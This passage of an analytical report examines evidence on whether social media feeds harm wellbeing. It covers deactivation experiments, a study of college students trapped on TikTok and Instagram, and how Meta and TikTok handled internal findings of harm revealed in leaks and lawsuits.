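The most direct way to test for harm is to pay people to stop using social media. In *The Welfare Effects of Social Media* (2020), Allcott, Braghieri and colleagues had a random group of Facebook users deactivate their accounts for the four weeks before the 2018 US midterm elections. The people who left watched more television alone, saw more of their friends and family, knew less about the news, and felt somewhat better. Allcott, Gentzkow and colleagues repeated the test on a larger scale before the 2020 election (*The Effect of Deactivating Facebook and Instagram on Users' Emotional State*, 2025). The table compares these results with those of the experiments that changed only the feed. A plus sign means that people felt better.

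| What changed | Participants | Effect on wellbeing |
|---|---|---|
| Left Facebook for four weeks, 2018 | 1,661 | +0.09 SD |
| Left Facebook for six weeks instead of one, 2020 | 19,857 | +0.06 SD |
| Left Instagram for six weeks instead of one, 2020 | 15,585 | +0.04 SD |
| Switched X from ranked to chronological | About 3,760 | −0.01 SD, not significant |
| Switched X from chronological to ranked | About 1,210 | −0.03 SD, not significant |
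| Alternative rankings on Facebook, Reddit and X | 9,386 | No detectable effect |

The gains from leaving are small but could matter across a large population. If Facebook lowers everyone's wellbeing by 0.06 standard deviations, about 11% of users feel as bad as only the unhappiest 10% would without it, which is roughly a million more people for every 100 million users. But participants in these experiments knew they had left, and people who expect to feel better may say they do.

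Gauthier and colleagues' figures for X imply a 95% confidence interval for the effect of switching ranking on that runs from about 0.10 SD worse to 0.04 SD better, so the harm could be as large as the benefit of quitting Facebook. Their estimate for switching ranking off is more precise and makes an improvement of more than about 0.03 SD unlikely.

There is a good argument that ranking must do some harm, because it gets people to use the product more, and using the product seems to make them feel slightly worse. But the effect would be tiny. If quitting altogether makes people feel better by 0.08 SD, ranking accounts for a quarter of the time they spend, and harm is proportional to time, then ranking makes them feel worse by 0.02 SD. A simple experiment would need about 39,000 people in each group to detect that. Piccardi and colleagues found that people felt about five points less angry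 and four points less sad, out of 100, while scrolling a feed with fewer hostile posts. When they asked about the whole week afterward, they found no significant difference.

The best study of a whole community gaining access to a social network predates ranked feeds. Facebook reached American colleges at different times from 2004 on, and *Social Media and Mental Health* (Braghieri, Levy and Makarin, 2022) compares changes in students' mental health at colleges that had just gained access with changes at colleges that had not. Facebook's arrival worsened an index of mental health by 0.085 standard deviations, and the paper's evidence suggests that students suffered from comparing themselves unfavorably with others. Colleges did not get Facebook in a random order, so the estimate assumes that students' mental health would otherwise have followed similar trends. Facebook launched the News Feed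 in September 2006, after it had spread to the colleges in the comparison. So if the estimate is right, a social network can lower wellbeing without a ranked feed.

### The dispute over teenagers

Jonathan Haidt, a social psychologist, argues in *The Anxious Generation* (2024) that smartphones and social media caused much of the rise in teenage depression and anxiety since the early 2010s, especially among girls. He cites the timing of that rise in several countries, the correlation between heavy use and depression, and experiments in which people cut back. Candice Odgers, a psychologist, replied in a review in *Nature* that researchers have looked hard for large effects and have found small, mixed or no associations. She also argued that causation may run the other way, with young people who already have mental health problems using social media more.

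Some of the disagreement is about what to measure. In a 2019 study of 355,358 adolescents, Amy Orben and Andrew Przybylski found that digital technology use explained at most 0.4% of the variation in wellbeing, which corresponds to a correlation of about 0.06. Haidt and the psychologist Jean Twenge objected that this average mixes television with social media and boys with girls, and that the link is stronger for girls who use social media heavily. Even a stronger correlation would not show whether social media use lowers wellbeing or low wellbeing leads to more use.

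Reviews of the experiments have not settled the matter. Christopher Ferguson pooled 27 experiments in 2024 and found no reliable effect on mental health. Haidt and his colleague Zach Rausch replied that Ferguson had mixed breaks of a few days, when people may feel withdrawal, with breaks of several weeks. Lemahieu and colleagues (2025) pooled ten studies of people who gave up social media for a time and found no significant change in mood or life satisfaction. Many participants in these experiments are college students or older adults, so the results are a poor guide to effects on 13-year-olds. The US National Academies concluded in December 2023 that research did not support the claim that social media changes adolescents' health across the whole population, though they accepted that some young people come to harm.

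Haidt's better reply to the null results is that a teenager who quits alone loses touch with friends who are still online, so an experiment on individuals may miss the benefit of everyone quitting together. The college study comes closest to testing this, because whole campuses got Facebook at once. Its estimate of the harm is about the same size as the gain when individuals quit Facebook in 2018. That is some evidence against a much larger group effect, but early Facebook was very different from the apps teenagers use now, and its users were college students. A small average harm to teenagers is plausible on this evidence, but nobody has yet shown that it is large enough to explain most of the rise in depression.

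### What a weak signal does to correction

Weak evidence helps companies most at the second step of the correction chain, where harm has to be attributed to a product's design. When the 2020 election studies came out, Nick Clegg, then Meta's president of global affairs, said they added to research finding little evidence that key features of Meta's platforms alone cause harmful polarization. That was a fair description of the results, but readers could easily take it to mean that the studies had shown the harm to be small. Companies also control much of what researchers need to produce stronger evidence. Bagchi and colleagues point out that platforms do not register major changes to their algorithms, and that Facebook had not updated the dataset they used since 2022.

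Regulators who blame ranking may also choose the wrong remedy by requiring chronological feeds. A chronological feed reduced outrage on Bluesky, but it increased untrustworthy content on Facebook and Instagram, and on X it did not undo the opinions people had formed under the ranked feed. A regulator worried about hostility would do better to ask for a ranking that gives hostile posts less weight. In the Bluesky experiment, a feed that limited toxic posts and very frequent posters reduced outrage, and after the election its users said they enjoyed Bluesky more than users of the engagement feed did.

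A more civil feed might do nothing for wellbeing if people feel worse because they compare themselves with others or lose time with friends. It might even keep them on the feed longer. In that case, a newest-first feed might help because it is duller and people stop using it sooner. Regulators who choose between these remedies need to decide which harm they want to reduce and measure that harm afterward. Measuring a change in wellbeing may take tens of thousands of participants.

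## Do users correct a product by complaining or leaving?

The economist Albert Hirschman set out the standard account of how customers discipline a company in *Exit, Voice, and Loyalty* (1970). Customers can leave, which he called exit, or complain, which he called voice. A company can see exit in its figures. Voice takes customers more effort, but they can use it to tell the company what is wrong. Exit can also weaken voice. Hirschman's examples include the Nigerian railway, which stayed bad after trucks began to compete with it because the customers who would have complained loudest switched to trucks.

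Users can correct a product by complaining or leaving only if they notice that they are worse off. They also need an alternative before they can leave, and the company has little reason to act on their complaints unless they matter to it. Users of a social network often have no alternative that their friends also use, and a user who complains but keeps scrolling costs the company very little.

People who quit Facebook for a few weeks in experiments felt slightly better on average, yet few users quit for good. Economists have tested two explanations: people stay because others do, and people use these products more than they want to.

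### What students would pay to leave together

In *When Product Markets Become Collective Traps*, Bursztyn, Handel and colleagues (2025) tested the first explanation on TikTok and Instagram with more than 1,000 American college students. They compared how much money a student would want to quit a platform alone with how the same student valued everyone on campus quitting together. Bursztyn, Handel and colleagues (2024) describe the method in detail in an earlier manuscript of the article.

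To measure how much money students would want to leave by themselves, the researchers asked each one a series of questions like "Would you deactivate your account for four weeks for this amount?" and narrowed the answer to a $20 range. A student who would accept $60 but not $40 was recorded as wanting $50. The researchers told students that a computer would set an amount for one student at each university, who would get a real offer only if that amount was at least as high as the price the student had given. Students therefore had a reason to answer honestly, because if they asked for too much they might miss an offer they would have liked, and if they asked for too little they might leave for less than the account was worth to them.

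Next, the researchers asked students for their price again, this time supposing that they had also offered all the other participating students at the university money to deactivate. Finally, they asked each student to choose between having all participants, including themselves, deactivate for four weeks and keeping things as they were. Students who preferred the shutdown then had to say whether they would still prefer it if they could instead keep the platform and receive, say, $40. Anyone who did was giving up $40 to have everyone off the platform. The other students would get just enough money to make up for their loss, so the student choosing for them had no need to feel guilty. If the student who chose the shutdown went back to the app early, the researchers would end the shutdown for everyone.

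These are the averages for active users:

| Four weeks | TikTok | Instagram |
|---|---|---|
| Payment wanted for leaving alone | $55 | $47 |
| Payment wanted for leaving when the others have been asked to leave too | $39 | $37 |
| Value of having everyone, oneself included, on the platform | −$24 | −$6 |
| Share of users who would give up money to have everyone leave | 60% | 46% |

The average TikTok user wanted $55 to quit while others stayed, but would have given up $24 to have everyone quit. Students who didn't use the platforms would have given up more, on average $65 to have TikTok shut down on campus and $39 for Instagram. UNSW's *How do social media platforms trap users in networks* (2026) gives older figures for TikTok, $59 and $28, which match the 2023 draft of the paper.

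The average for Instagram is weak evidence of harm. Students' answers varied so much that its 95% confidence interval runs from about −$20 to +$7, compared with −$34 to −$14 for TikTok. The median Instagram user valued keeping everyone on the platform at $10. Instagram traps a large minority of these students, but the experiment doesn't show that it makes the average user worse off.

The researchers also asked whether students would prefer to live in a world without the platform. 33% of TikTok users and 57% of Instagram users said yes, the reverse of the apps' order in the priced question. This question involved no money and covered the whole world permanently, while the priced question covered one campus for four weeks. Quite a few students apparently wanted a shared break from TikTok without wishing it had never existed.

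### Why each student stays

The three average prices determine a payoff table for TikTok. If a campus where nobody uses TikTok is worth zero to the average user, a campus where everyone uses it is worth −$24. A student who leaves alone is $55 worse off than if they had stayed, which puts them at −$79. If the others leave, staying is worth $39 more than leaving too.

| | The other students stay | The other students leave |
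|---|---|---|
| **This student stays** | −$24 | +$39 |
| **This student leaves** | −$79 | $0 |

This student does better by staying, whatever the others do. But if everyone reasons this way, each ends up at −$24, when they could all have had $0 by leaving together. Game theorists call this a prisoner's dilemma. Instagram's figures have the same structure, with −$6 and +$37 in the top row and −$53 and $0 in the bottom row.

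The +$39 makes the trap harder to escape, because most students would still want TikTok if the others left. If they wanted it only because others were on it, they could agree to leave and nobody would have a reason to go back. Only 8% of TikTok users would leave alone without being paid, and about 28% would if the others had been asked to leave too. A campus pledge might therefore keep some people off the app, but most would be tempted to break it. Bursztyn and colleagues suggest that students may still want TikTok because they enjoy being among the few with access, or because they want it for information but dislike its social side.

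A company can't see any of this from usage data alone, which shows only that users stay. An A/B test changes the app for a small random group while nearly everyone else stays where they were, so it measures something close to the $55 but not the −$24, which depends on what would happen if everybody left.

Companies can even gain by making the trap worse. In *Product market traps in social media*, a policy brief on the research, Bursztyn, Handel and colleagues (2026) point out that a company can increase demand for its product by making life without it less pleasant. In their examples, TikTok hides comments from people without accounts, and X blocks full threads. Suppose a feature like this lowers the payoff from being the only one to leave from −$79 to −$90 and does nothing for users. Users would then want $66 to leave instead of $55, so the app would look more valuable although nobody is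 better off.

More competition may not help either. Users can switch to a rival app, but if everyone moves there, staying off that app will also mean being left out. The brief says it isn't obvious that splitting the market among more platforms would weaken the trap.

### Objections to the experiment

The participants were students, and most were women. Students spend much of their social lives with one another, so they may feel more pressure to be on an app than older adults do. Only 57% of TikTok users and 46% of Instagram users agreed to take part in a deactivation study, and those who refused probably valued the apps more. Among Instagram users who refused, 39% said they would prefer a world without Instagram, compared with 57% of those who took part. Weighting the two groups by size gives about 47%, which is lower than the published figure but still a large share of users.

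Students may also have doubted that the mass deactivation would happen. The researchers said they would carry it out at any university where they recruited two-thirds of the students. They never came close, and they acknowledge that their instructions may have bordered on deception. Participants in the Instagram experiment put the chance of successful recruitment at 45% on average. Those who thought it more likely did not put a higher value on keeping Instagram, so disbelief probably doesn't explain the negative figures. But each student had only a small chance of deciding for everyone, so their answers about the mass deactivation were closer to an opinion survey than the prices they gave for leaving on their own.

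Bursztyn and colleagues have no comparable check on the length of the break. Students may find four weeks without Instagram attractive because the period ends, and the experiment's instructions described it as "taking a break". The researchers do not establish whether students would agree to stay off for longer, or would go back after the month.

The way the researchers asked for prices could also have widened the gap. A student could report a negative value for having everyone on the platform but not for having an account, because anyone who wants to leave alone can do so for free. To test whether this mattered, the researchers assumed that every student who asked for $0 to leave alone would have paid $210 to do it. The average payment students required to leave alone was still positive, at $38 for TikTok and $19 for Instagram.

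Bursztyn and colleagues also asked users of navigation apps such as Google Maps the same questions. These students wanted $49 to give up the apps alone, and they valued everyone having them at $17. The second value was still positive, which suggests that the questions don't automatically produce negative answers. But the $32 drop is the hardest result to explain away, because missing out should hardly matter with navigation apps. The researchers suggest that some students may dislike big technology companies or seeing other people on their phones.

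The fall for Instagram was $53, which is $21 more than the $32 fall for navigation apps, and the difference is statistically significant. If such dislikes or the wording caused the whole $32 fall, and lowered the values of the social apps by the same amount, the corrected values would be about +$8 for TikTok and +$26 for Instagram. This correction may be too large, since some of the fall for navigation apps may be real. Still, the experiment is better evidence that the price users would ask to quit alone overstates what these apps are worth to them than that they would be better off without the apps.

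Some of the brief's authors now have a commercial interest in the subject, having founded a company, Nomo, that works with retailers and other firms to organize shared time away from social media. The brief discloses this and says it is an open question whether many people will adopt such schemes.

### Using a product more than one wants to

The researchers asked users who would prefer a world without the platform why they still used it. The most common answer was fear of missing out, given by 76% of these Instagram users and 40% of these TikTok users. Addiction was close behind for TikTok, at 33%, compared with 11% for Instagram. When the TikTok users who would prefer a world without it were asked how they would feel if they alone left, 33% said they wouldn't much mind and 17% expected to benefit. Social pressure poorly explains why users in these last two groups stay.

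In *Digital Addiction* (2021), Allcott, Gentzkow and Song measured how much of people's social media use comes from habit and weak self-control. In a 2020 experiment covering six platforms and roughly 2,000 American adults, they gave some participants temporary incentives to use social media less. Those participants' use stayed lower after the incentives stopped, which suggests that using social media today makes people want to use it more later. If people used these apps only because they enjoyed them at the time, their use should have returned to normal.

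In one study, some participants could set limits on their future screen time. A person with perfect self-control would have no use for such limits, but participants who could set them used social media substantially less. Participants also paid little attention to how habits form and were only partly aware of their self-control problems, so people may protect themselves less than they would want to if they understood the problem better.

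Using a model fitted to these results, Allcott and colleagues estimate that self-control problems cause 31% of social media use. Someone who spends 100 minutes a day on these apps would then have chosen in advance to spend about 69, so their recorded time would be about 45% higher than the time they want to spend. The experiment supports the exact percentage less directly than it supports the claim that self-control matters, because the percentage depends on the model's assumptions. The participants were also using social media during the first year of the pandemic, when many had fewer other things to do.

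A time limit can help a person with a self-control problem even if nobody else uses one. For a student who mainly fears missing out, the same limit may make things worse by moving them toward the −$79 in the payoff table. Someone with both problems may set a limit and then remove it when their friends make plans in the app. Habit also slows exit, because people may keep opening an app after it has become worse. The company may then not see use fall until long after the change that caused it.

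### When companies respond

Facebook's 2018 ranking change led users both to leave and to complain. The company responded within months when it lost daily users in India, but it took years to reduce the weight its ranking gave to comments and shares, even though many users had said in surveys that their feeds had got worse. Their complaints did the company little harm as long as they kept coming back.

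The response in India also shows how exit can push a company in the wrong direction. Facebook put back some of the video it had cut partly for users' own good. That may have been right, since users in India may have liked the videos. But Facebook would have seen the same drop in users if the videos had held people's attention without doing them any good. When people stop using a product, the company can't tell from their exit alone whether the product has become worse or easier to put down.

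Complaining should work best when a company makes a sudden, obvious change that many people dislike. They then have the same complaint at the same time, they can say which change caused it, and the company can restore the old version. Harms such as lost sleep or a habit of comparing oneself with others are harder to complain about because they build up over months and affect people differently. People may blame their jobs or themselves, and even those who blame the app can't name an earlier version they want back.

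X gives negative weights to blocks, mutes and reports, so these controls work as a kind of complaint. They can help a user who is tired of a particular account. They are much less useful to someone who enjoyed every post but regrets spending an hour on them, and a student who wishes the whole campus would log off cannot use them to say so.

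## What do companies do with their own findings of harm?

Users rarely tell a company that its app makes them sleep less or dislike their bodies, but the company's researchers can ask them and test whether a different design helps. Outsiders know about this research mainly from leaks and lawsuits. Most of the research revealed this way concerns Meta, and the people who chose what to quote from it were often trying to prove misconduct.

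### From finding to decision

A research team interviews or surveys users, or studies usage data, and recommends a change. A product team builds it and runs an A/B test to check whether it has the intended effect and stays within the company's guardrail metrics. These set limits on how far a launch may lower use, revenue or anything else the company wants to protect. If the change breaks a limit, the product team has to weaken it, drop it, or persuade senior executives to accept the loss.

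Some guardrails are useful, such as one on crashes that stops a team from launching a feature that raises clicks but breaks the app on older phones. But when the harm is overuse, a guardrail on time spent rules out the fixes that would work best. School districts suing Meta, TikTok and other companies quote hundreds of internal documents in a court brief, *Plaintiffs’ Corrected Omnibus Opposition to Defendants’ Motions for Summary Judgment* (2025). One TikTok report on a screen-time tool for minors listed time in the app as a guardrail, and the tool passed because that time showed no statistically significant change.

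Meta also limited how much a ranking change could worsen its safety metrics. According to the districts, the limit was looser for teenagers (0.24%) than for users overall (0.1%). If a hundred changes each used the full allowance and the effects compounded, harm would rise by 27% for teenagers and 11% for users overall. Meta may have set the looser limit because measurements on a smaller group are noisier, but its own expert witness conceded that the rule could plausibly protect teenagers less than it should.

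Staff also had personal reasons to avoid changes that lowered use. Arturo Béjar, a former engineering director, told jurors in August 2026 that Meta based performance reviews and pay for people who worked on user-facing products mostly on user numbers and time spent (Ortutay, 2026, *Instagram took ‘don’t ask, don’t tell’ approach to kids, former engineer testifies*). George Volichenko, a former Meta data scientist, testified that managers feared having to explain a large drop to their superiors (The Next Web, *Meta refused to switch a teen safety tool on by default*).

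The table compares six cases.

| Finding | Proposal | Cost in use or revenue | What the company did |
|---|---|---|---|
| Many teenage girls compare their looks on Instagram | Disable beauty filters, show less fashion and celebrity content | Unknown | Rejected the plan on filters |
| Like counts encourage comparison | Hide them from other users | 1% of revenue, 0.3% of time | Launched it 14 months late, as an option |
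| Half of Instagram users report a bad experience within a week | More money and priority for wellbeing work | Unknown | Gave no reply |
| Some teenagers can't stop scrolling | Break reminders, on by default | Feared but not tested | Made them optional in 2021 and the default in 2024 |
| People feel better after a week off Facebook | A full-scale study | None directly | Stopped the study |
| Teenagers average 108.5 minutes a day on TikTok | A prompt after 60 minutes | 1.5 minutes a day | Launched it and did not strengthen it |

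### Body image and like counts

Instagram's researchers surveyed 22,410 users and concluded that the app made body image issues worse for one in three teenage girls. In another survey, of more than 50,000 people, 48% of teenage girls said they often or always compared their appearance with other people's on Instagram. These are users' own judgments, which are weaker evidence of cause than an experiment. One internal presentation gave a narrower version of the one-in-three finding: 32% of teenage girls said Instagram made them feel worse when they already felt bad about their bodies. Some results favored the company. In Britain, 21% of respondents said Instagram made them feel worse and 33% said it made them feel better, according to the Los Angeles Times article *Multiple states investigating Instagram over efforts to get children active* (2021).

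*Case Study on Online Youth Harms* (2023), a draft paper from Harvard's Kennedy School, counts 70 recommendations in the 19 internal studies on teenagers that Frances Haugen disclosed. Some would have changed what people saw, such as by showing fewer fashion posts and more from close friends. Another 20 concerned education and outreach, which would not have changed the product. Zuckerberg rejected a 2019 proposal to disable beauty filters, although several senior executives, including Instagram head Adam Mosseri, supported it.

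The same paper gives unusually full results for Project Daisy, Instagram's test of hiding like counts from everyone except the person who posted. After seven weeks, younger users compared their likes with other people's less often, by about 0.14 SD, and cared a little less about how many they got. But there was no visible gain in their general wellbeing. When researchers asked how good they felt while looking at their feed, their average answer was 3.51, compared with 3.52 in the control group.

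The losses were also small. Instagram's revenue fell by 1.0%, with a margin of error of 0.9 percentage points, and time spent fell by 0.29%. Among teenagers, the fall in time spent was too small to distinguish from zero, although they wrote 2.7% fewer comments. Hiding like counts only for teenagers would apparently have reduced their time on Instagram very little.

The researchers tentatively recommended launching Daisy on Instagram in March 2020, but called it "a judgment call" and cited favorable reactions from policymakers, the press and academics as one reason. Staff later considered blocking it because it missed commercial targets. Instagram launched it in May 2021 as an option that users had to turn on, saying that some people found like counts useful. According to the districts' brief, only 3.48% of young users turned it on between January 2023 and March 2025. Texas Public Radio's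 *Meta, states agree to $17 billion settlement in child safety trial* (2026) reports that Meta agreed to stop showing like counts on minors' posts in a settlement with US states in August 2026, more than six years after the researchers' recommendation.

Béjar brought Zuckerberg a broader measure of harm in October 2021, while working for Meta as a consultant. In internal research, 51% of Instagram users said they had had a bad or harmful experience in the previous seven days, and 39.4% of 13- to 15-year-olds reported negative social comparison. Such a survey can pick up harms like unwanted messages or a long run of individually harmless diet tips, which a company misses if it counts only posts that break its rules. But "bad or harmful" is a broad category, and the 51% figure doesn't show how many of these experiences resulted from Instagram's design.

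Béjar asked for more funding and higher priority for wellbeing work, and the districts say Zuckerberg never replied. Other executives had asked for more staff for this work in 2019 and earlier in 2021, also without success.

### Tools that few people used

In 2021, Instagram launched Take a Break, a feature that reminds people to pause after they have used the app for a set time. Staff knew that most users never change their settings, and forecast that fewer than 1% of teenagers would use the feature if they had to turn it on themselves. But the team couldn't even test a version that was on by default. Leaders feared that launching one would reduce use of the app, and regarded the launch as a "one-way door" because switching off a safety feature later would look bad.

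The reported figures for how many teenagers used it are all below 2%, though they probably measure different things. Volichenko's team found that fewer than 0.165% turned it on and then took a break. The districts cite an adoption rate of 0.45%, and an internal document shown to Mosseri at trial in August 2026 put use at 1.8%, according to Michigan Public's *Instagram head Adam Mosseri testifies in defense of Meta in child safety trial* (2026).

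In 2021 Mosseri wrote that more than 90% of teenagers who set the reminders kept them on. Even by the highest usage figure, that means about 16 in every 1,000 teenagers kept them on. Mosseri confirmed in court that Meta had never disclosed how few used the feature.

Meta had some good answers. Its lawyer said that even a tiny percentage amounted to hundreds of thousands of teenagers, and Volichenko agreed. Volichenko also declined to call the company's message about the tool a sham, saying it was accurate but the goal had not been ambitious enough. Mosseri testified that "most teens didn't want it", according to The Jerusalem Post (2026). That claim is harder to support with low uptake, because people tend to leave settings alone whether they like them or not.

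The same caution applies to Meta's later success. Since late 2024, Take a Break has been on by default for teenagers, and Meta says that 97% of users aged 13 to 15 keep the default restrictions. But anyone under 16 needs a parent's permission to remove them, so the figure doesn't show whether teenagers want them. Teenagers can also dismiss the reminder with a tap, which is one reason Béjar called the feature "designed to fail". To call the new default a correction, we would also need evidence that teenagers now spend less unwanted time on the app. Mosseri said only that the reminders had helped less than the company hoped.

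TikTok's time limit has the same weakness. The tool prompted teenagers after 60 minutes by default, according to OPB's *States probed TikTok for years* (2024), citing a Kentucky lawsuit. In TikTok's test, average use fell from 108.5 minutes a day to 107. Manila Bulletin (2024) reports that the state alleges an executive, Zhu Wenjia, approved the tool on condition that its effect on "core metrics" was minimal.

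TikTok's first measure of success was public trust gained through media coverage, and its measures did not include lower screen time, according to ABC News' *TikTok was aware of risks kids and teens face on its platform*. The company allegedly planned to "revisit the design" if teenagers cut their use by more than 10%. A 10% cut would have left average use at about 98 minutes, whereas average use would have fallen by at least 45% if every teenager had stopped at the 60-minute prompt. The state's account suggests that TikTok would have seen even a fairly modest reduction in use as a problem.

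### The study that Meta stopped

In late 2019 Meta's researchers designed Project Mercury, an experiment that could test cause and effect better than their surveys. They planned to ask randomly chosen people to stop using Facebook and Instagram for a month and compare them with people who kept using them. The survey firm Nielsen would help collect the data. In a pilot, people who stopped using Facebook for a week reported less depression, anxiety, loneliness and social comparison, and Meta then ended the project.

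The school districts accuse Meta of burying the result. Meta says it stopped the study because the method was flawed, according to The National's *Meta buried 'causal' evidence of social media harm, US court filings allege* (2025). Legal Reader quotes Meta spokesman Andy Stone as saying that the researchers tried to keep participants' expectations from influencing their answers, and that the pilot showed they had failed. The objection is serious and applies equally to the academic experiments in which people quit Facebook.

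Some Meta staff doubted that expectations explained the whole effect. Nick Clegg, then a policy executive, asked whether the company could attribute all of it to media coverage, and another employee wrote that the study showed a causal effect on social comparison. The academic researchers published their results anyway, so readers could judge how much expectations mattered. The districts quote the direction of the effects in Meta's pilot but not their size, so the benefit may have been similarly small.

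The districts also say that Meta lied to the US Senate in December 2020 by answering "No" when asked whether it could determine if increased use among teenage girls was correlated with signs of depression. The pilot alone is weak support for that accusation, because the districts describe it as a test of Facebook users, not of teenage girls. It does show that Meta had relevant evidence about users in general and chose not to publish it.

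### When research changed the objective

YouTube has twice changed what it optimizes. In 2012 it shifted its recommendations from clicks toward watch time, and views immediately fell by 20%, according to a 2021 blog post by Cristos Goodrow, an engineering executive there. YouTube later decided that watch time wasn't enough and began asking some viewers to rate videos from one to five stars. It counts time spent on videos rated four or five stars as "valued watchtime", and a model predicts how people who didn't answer would have rated what they watched.

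This affects everyone's recommendations, but satisfaction is still a proxy for wellbeing, since a viewer may give five stars to a video that kept them up until two in the morning.

In 2022, Facebook's data scientists published a case in which sending fewer notifications benefited both users and the company. Visits fell at first, but use and satisfaction rose over the longer run. A test lasting a few weeks would have shown mostly the drop in visits, and a strict guardrail could have blocked the change. Meta was slower to let people silence notifications altogether. Its safety teams had proposed such tools since 2017, according to the districts, but Instagram didn't launch Quiet Mode until 2023. The feature was off by default, and 0.26% of users turned it on.

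Instagram's researchers later found a commercial reason to reduce overuse. According to a 2023 presentation quoted in the US District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order Denying Defendant's Motion for Summary Judgment* (2026), teenagers whose social media use interfered with their lives were 2.1 times as likely to delete Instagram. The company turned on break reminders by default in 2024. The states had sued by then, so the timing doesn't show whether the research or the lawsuit influenced the decision more.

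### Which documents can outsiders check?

Mosseri complained in court that lawyers and reporters take "small bits from much larger documents". His complaint is fair in the case of Project Daisy, Instagram's test of hiding like counts. The school districts quote an employee who wrote that the change could improve wellbeing "for almost everyone", but the survey results show that people compared likes less, with no clear change in how they felt.

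The remedy is to read the whole document where possible. The Haugen documents are the easiest to check because Harvard researchers have put them in a searchable collection called FBarchive, which includes the studies of body image and the results of Project Daisy. In March 2026 the plaintiffs refiled some exhibits to the districts' brief in partly unsealed form, according to the docket of the US District Court for the Northern District of California. In June the judge rejected requests to seal material cited in her order when the only reason given was that it was "confidential" or "proprietary".

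TikTok's documents are harder to check. Louisville Public Media (2024) reported that a state judge sealed the entire Kentucky complaint after journalists managed to read text that had been badly redacted. The Nebraska Attorney General has since released extracts from internal documents, but a prosecutor chose those extracts, as in the Kentucky complaint.

### Why a company might stop looking

Researchers at Meta knew their findings could become evidence. During Project Mercury, one employee asked whether keeping bad results private would make the company look like tobacco firms that knew cigarettes were harmful. When Meta began a study of 4,000 American teenagers in 2023, someone objected to giving it a catchy acronym in case it leaked. A lawyer for the states read Mosseri another exchange, in which employees discussed legal advice to limit the data in a presentation to him because of "litigation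 exposure". Mosseri said that he hadn't known about the exchange and that it made sense for staff to check that the information was accurate.

One former employee, Volichenko, testified that Instagram staff routinely labeled documents as confidential legal communications if the company wouldn't want the public to see them. He also said that when he reported how few teenagers used Take a Break, he was told that his team existed partly to protect Meta from coming lawsuits.

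A company can have a financial reason not to study harm even if it has no bad motives. Suppose a study may reveal a harm that would cost $100 million to repair. If the company finds the harm and leaves it in place, it expects to pay $500 million in court. If it never looks, it expects to pay $50 million, because plaintiffs will struggle to prove what it knew. A company that cares only about these costs won't run the study, since finding the harm would cost at least $100 million. Its decision would change if the expected penalty for not looking rose above $100 million, but not if the $500 million penalty rose to $1 billion.

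These invented numbers leave out the commercial value of research, which can reveal why people delete an app or ignore its notifications. Fear of lawsuits did not end Meta's research on overuse after the 2021 leak. In 2023 it surveyed about 60,000 adults and teenagers in 12 countries, but the districts say it never disclosed the results of that survey or of the study of 4,000 teenagers. A company can learn from private research and still withhold the evidence outsiders need to demand a fix. The August 2026 settlement addresses part of this problem by giving an independent auditor broad access to Meta's information and the right to report to the states.

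## What changed after Facebook's internal documents were published in 2021?

In 2021, outsiders saw much more of Facebook's private research than they usually see of any company's. Frances Haugen, who worked on the team that dealt with misinformation and election interference, copied tens of thousands of pages from the company's internal network before leaving that May. The Wall Street Journal began publishing articles based on them in mid-September. Haugen identified herself on television on October 3 and testified to a Senate subcommittee two days later. Congress received redacted copies, which a consortium of 17 American news organizations obtained and began reporting on in late October.

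Haugen also filed at least eight complaints with the Securities and Exchange Commission, the US regulator that protects investors. No American regulator was responsible for how feeds rank posts, but a company that misleads its shareholders can break securities law. Her complaints therefore compared Facebook's public statements with its internal research.

The disclosure is a useful test of the optimists' view. Facebook's researchers had already detected several harms and traced some of them to the product's design, and journalists, lawmakers and parents could now read the results. If secrecy was the main obstacle, repairs should have followed fairly soon.

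| Date | Event | Time since the first articles |
|---|---|---|
| September 2021 | Facebook pauses Instagram Kids | 2 weeks |
| November 2021 | State attorneys general announce a joint investigation | 2 months |
| February 2022 | Senators introduce the Kids Online Safety Act | 5 months |
| March 2022 | Instagram launches parental supervision in the US | 6 months |
| August 2024 | Meta closes CrowdTangle, a tool for tracking public posts | 2 years 11 months |
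| September 2024 | Instagram launches Teen Accounts | 3 years |
| January 2025 | Meta relaxes its moderation rules | 3 years 4 months |
| August 2026 | Meta agrees to design changes in a settlement with the states | 4 years 11 months |

### New protections for teenagers

Facebook's quickest response was to pause Instagram Kids, a version of Instagram for children under 13 that it had not yet launched. Attorneys general had already asked Facebook to drop the project in May 2021. Facebook later added parental supervision to Instagram, but only as an optional tool.

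Teen Accounts were a bigger change because Instagram enrolled teenagers automatically. Fairplay's *Teen Accounts, Broken Promises* (2025), which the child safety group published with Béjar, other campaigners and academic researchers, lists Meta's promises: the accounts are private by default and have the strictest settings for messages and sensitive content, and Instagram tells teenagers to leave the app after 60 minutes a day and mutes notifications between 10 pm and 7 am. Duffy's *Facebook and Instagram's 'addictive design' may violate European law, EU Commission finds* adds that 16- and 17-year-olds can opt out of some of these settings themselves, and that the protections depend on teenagers giving their real age.

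Meta announced the accounts just before a House committee considered the Kids Online Safety Act. Fairplay called the timing "almost certainly not coincidental", which is plausible but inferred from the dates. Many states had also been suing Meta since 2023.

### Do the tools work?

Researchers from Cybersecurity for Democracy, a group based at New York University and Northeastern University, worked on the 2025 report. They compared their method to crash-testing a car. They tested 47 of the 53 Instagram safety features listed on Meta's website, using accounts they set up for invented teenagers, supervising parents, and people trying to contact or harass teenagers. Béjar ran the first tests in March 2025, and the researchers worked with him on another round in June and July. They rated a feature red if it no longer existed or if someone could get around it in less than three minutes.

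Researchers tested 47 of Instagram's safety tools for teenagers and rated 30 red, nine yellow and eight green. Nine of the red tools never appeared during testing and had apparently been discontinued. Fairplay's press release, *Instagram Teen Accounts fail to protect children, safety tools testing reveals* (2025), claims that only 17% worked as Meta described, but the ratings don't support a figure that low. The researchers gave yellow ratings to working tools that users had to turn on themselves or that reduced a harm without preventing it, and these tools could still do exactly what Meta said they would. The 64% rated red is better evidence that the tools failed.

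When tested in March, an adult account could message teenagers who didn't follow it, although Meta had said this was impossible. Meta later appeared to have fixed the problem, but it had not blocked existing contacts or deleted existing conversations.

Meta told the BBC that the report misrepresented its tools, and that it had moved features such as Take a Break into other tools rather than abandoning them (*Instagram teen accounts still show suicide content, study claims*). It also said that teenagers with the new protections saw less sensitive content, had less unwanted contact, and spent less time on Instagram at night. Those are the right outcomes to measure, but Meta's statement included no figures for them, and the researchers had none either. Their test accounts could show whether a safeguard failed, but not how often real teenagers were harmed as a result.

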